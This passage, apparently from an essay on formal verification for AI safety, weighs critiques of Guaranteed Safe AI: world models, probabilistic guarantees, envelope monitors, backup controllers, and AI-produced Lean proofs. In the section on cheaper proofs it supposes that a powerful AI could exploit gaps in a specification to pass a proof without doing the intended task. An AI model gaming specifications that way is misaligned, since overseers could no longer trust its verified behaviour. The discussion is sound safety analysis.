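The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs the checker would refuse. Sun and Su's proofs made it possible to accept most of the small kernel programs that Linux had rejected. Much more could be lost with advanced AI, because the checker might refuse every large neural network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that restricting AI to verified tools would be uncompetitive. A worldwide rule enforced by the chips would remove that disadvantage by binding everyone, but it would require even more international agreement than ARIA's gatekeepers would.

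When each action needs its own proof, blocking an action that lacks one can be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, can't just stop steering when a proof is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, as in the Simplex architecture.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects instead that a proof follows from stated rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could reason from. It adds that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect.

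Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on the specification. For a DNA synthesis machine, an engineer could plausibly prove that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, because that requires only comparing text. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for a system that would verify that the risk from a new sequence stays below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds considers this far beyond current biology, pointing to human RNA whose function nobody knows.

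The difficulty arises in software as well as biology. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. A proof can show that the program itself behaves as intended, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a world model that includes every system the program might affect.

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday phenomena, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. Other commenters dispute how far this helps. One doubts that anyone could predict the details of how water freezes from the fundamental laws without having observed it. In practice, engineers combine theory with measurements, which are fallible evidence.

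Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can describe a person by a set of possible actions, and the verifier can require safety for all of them. In an invented example, a household robot must stop before anyone could reach it. It moves at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, covering 0.25 metres. If the model allows for people approaching at up to 2 metres per second, the robot must start braking when someone is 1.25 metres away. If it allows for a sprint at 10 metres per second, the distance is 5.25 metres, and the robot could hardly move in an ordinary home. Allowing for more possible actions makes the proof more trustworthy but the robot less useful.

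It is also unclear what such a set would look like for conversation. People have a top running speed, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a persuasive AI could lead them to do. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would model human psychology cautiously, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan to work, while a safety proof must cover every situation that the specification mentions. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model.

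The best argument from supporters of the proposal is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, only one with a known limit. Dalrymple and colleagues explain how doubts about the model could enter such a limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

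(1 − ε)^n.

Even if the proof is flawless, the guarantee is no stronger than the evidence for ε, the chance of a modelling error at each step. For a controller that takes one step an hour, a 99% guarantee over a year of 8,760 steps requires ε to be at most about one in 870,000. By the rule of three, an operator relying on observations alone would need about 2.6 million hours, or roughly 300 years, without a modelling error to support that figure. The operator could instead observe 300 similar systems for a year, if their errors were independent.

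Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. A critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, so an envelope monitor that checks the model is useful if it detects an error in time for the backup to act.

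### Cheaper proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had to assume that AI would soon become much better at finding proofs, and it has. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into the language of the proof assistant Lean, then proved the code correct for every possible input. In August, OpenAI released solutions, with formal proofs in Lean, to ten mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* a cost of less than $2,000 per problem, excluding any money spent on problems the model failed to solve.

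Many more results followed in the autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with versions for Lean. This statement about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations had been open since the late 1970s.

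These results weaken one of the oldest objections to proofs, that developers must redo them after every change to the code. As an invented example, suppose that writing an agent's world model and specification costs $200,000, proving that the agent meets the specification costs $1 million, and certification saves $1 per action. Certification then breaks even after 1.2 million actions. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to $2,000, certification breaks even after 202,000 actions, and each new version of the agent costs only another $2,000 to certify, as long as the model and specification still apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expected such savings because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods but must rerun tests for each new system.

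Even if proofs were free, the break-even point in this example would fall only to 200,000 actions, because someone would still have to write the model and the specification. In mathematics, that work is often already done. Mathematicians agreed decades ago on exactly what VP ≠ VNP means, so proving it settled the question they cared about. But there is no agreed mathematical definition of harmless AI advice.

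Simple software can have the same problem. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification and has a very short proof, but it doesn't compress anything. A powerful AI searching for a program with an easy proof could exploit gaps in a specification that are much harder to notice. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

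Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. Suppose one specification for a chatbot counts only physical injury as harm, while another also counts financial loss. An AI might find that they conflict over whether the chatbot may advise someone to leave a secure job to start a business. A proof can establish that the chatbot follows either specification, but people have to decide which one they want.
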